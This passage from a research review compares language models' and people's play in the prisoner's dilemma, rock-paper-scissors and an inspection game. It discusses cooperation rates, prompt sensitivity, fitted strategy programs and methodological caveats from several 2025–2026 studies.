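The last round allows a closer comparison, because the models knew the game would end after round 10 and there is human data from games of known length. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10. The two models would therefore treat a trusting partner very differently in the last round, even though their overall cooperation rates are only 15 points apart.

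These results also go out of date quickly. The cooperation rate rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Developers have since released newer models, and this pattern gives no basis for predicting how those would play.

A better test of similarity is whether a model changes its behaviour when people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) used five small open models to try to reproduce an earlier experiment, in which people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner but only 29% when partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Phi Mini cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners, so its higher rate was close to the human 56% but came from the opposite condition. This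 is minor evidence, from old models and 100-round trials.

Other researchers have had more success. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced people's overall patterns of cooperation without being given invented personalities. The researchers also used the models to predict behavior in new games, and preregistered these predictions for later experiments to test. Like a Q-learner, a language model can be useful for predicting group averages even if it would be an unusual partner in a game.

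The prompt may matter as much as the model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 in the prisoner's dilemma. It examines how their cooperation varies with the format of the persona, the wording of the instructions and the way the prompt presents earlier rounds. A researcher who tries only one prompt cannot tell whether a gap between a model and people would remain if the wording changed.

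Teo (2026) reviews fifteen studies in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* and finds that models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people. But many of those studies took their human figures from earlier literature, and few reported effect sizes that could be compared across studies. The review also relies heavily on older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% is a clear exception to the claim that models are more cooperative.

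### The same programmed opponents for people and models

Giving both groups the same opponent removes some of these problems. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play rock-paper-scissors against the same 15 programs that 411 people had played in an earlier experiment. Each person had played 300 rounds against one of the programs. The models had the same payoffs as the people, and their instructions were based on the human ones.

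Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the programs that followed fixed patterns, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of the match, people were winning at a similar rate. GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller open model, won less often as the match went on, perhaps because it could not use such a long history.

The researchers then searched for short computer programs that could predict each group's choices. The best simple program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The best programs for the two Gemini models kept separate counts depending on the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept even finer counts. This resembles the difference between fictitious play and the model-based learner, which can detect patterns that don't show up in overall counts.

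The program that best described people predicted the models' choices less well, and the reverse was also true. Wang and colleagues treat these programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, because different processes can produce the same choices. The program for people also describes an average person, and an expert might keep more detailed counts.

Winning here only requires predicting the opponent, so this test leaves out most of what makes games of conflicting interest difficult. Everyone did worse against the programs that adapted to their opponent, which are more realistic substitutes for people.

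Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used opponents that model the other player. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee should work only when expecting an inspection. People and language models each played 150 rounds as the employee against an influence model, which accounts for its own effect on the other player.

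| Player | Average payoff per round | When asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0.545 | Not tested |
| **GPT-5** | 0.533 | Not tested |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.371 | 0.556 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.359 | 0.502 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 matched them only when it was told to predict the employer's choice first, the same instruction that had helped GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time, whatever the employer did.

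GPT-5 clearly outscored people in rock-paper-scissors. Each opponent reasoned at one of three levels, from simple reactions to anticipating a player who was anticipating it, and GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse.

People had three seconds to choose in that game, while GPT-5 could reason at length before each move. That handicap may be realistic for predicting how GPT-5 would do against a hurried person, but it makes the result harder to interpret as a difference in understanding. With a minute to think, people might also have worked out the cleverer opponents' strategies.

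The sample sizes are also misleading. Sohail and colleagues ran the models 2,099 times and tested 251 people, but runs of the same model with the same prompt varied very little, while people varied a great deal. Another thousand runs would measure GPT-5's response to that prompt more precisely, but they wouldn't show how it would play if the prompt described the game in different words.
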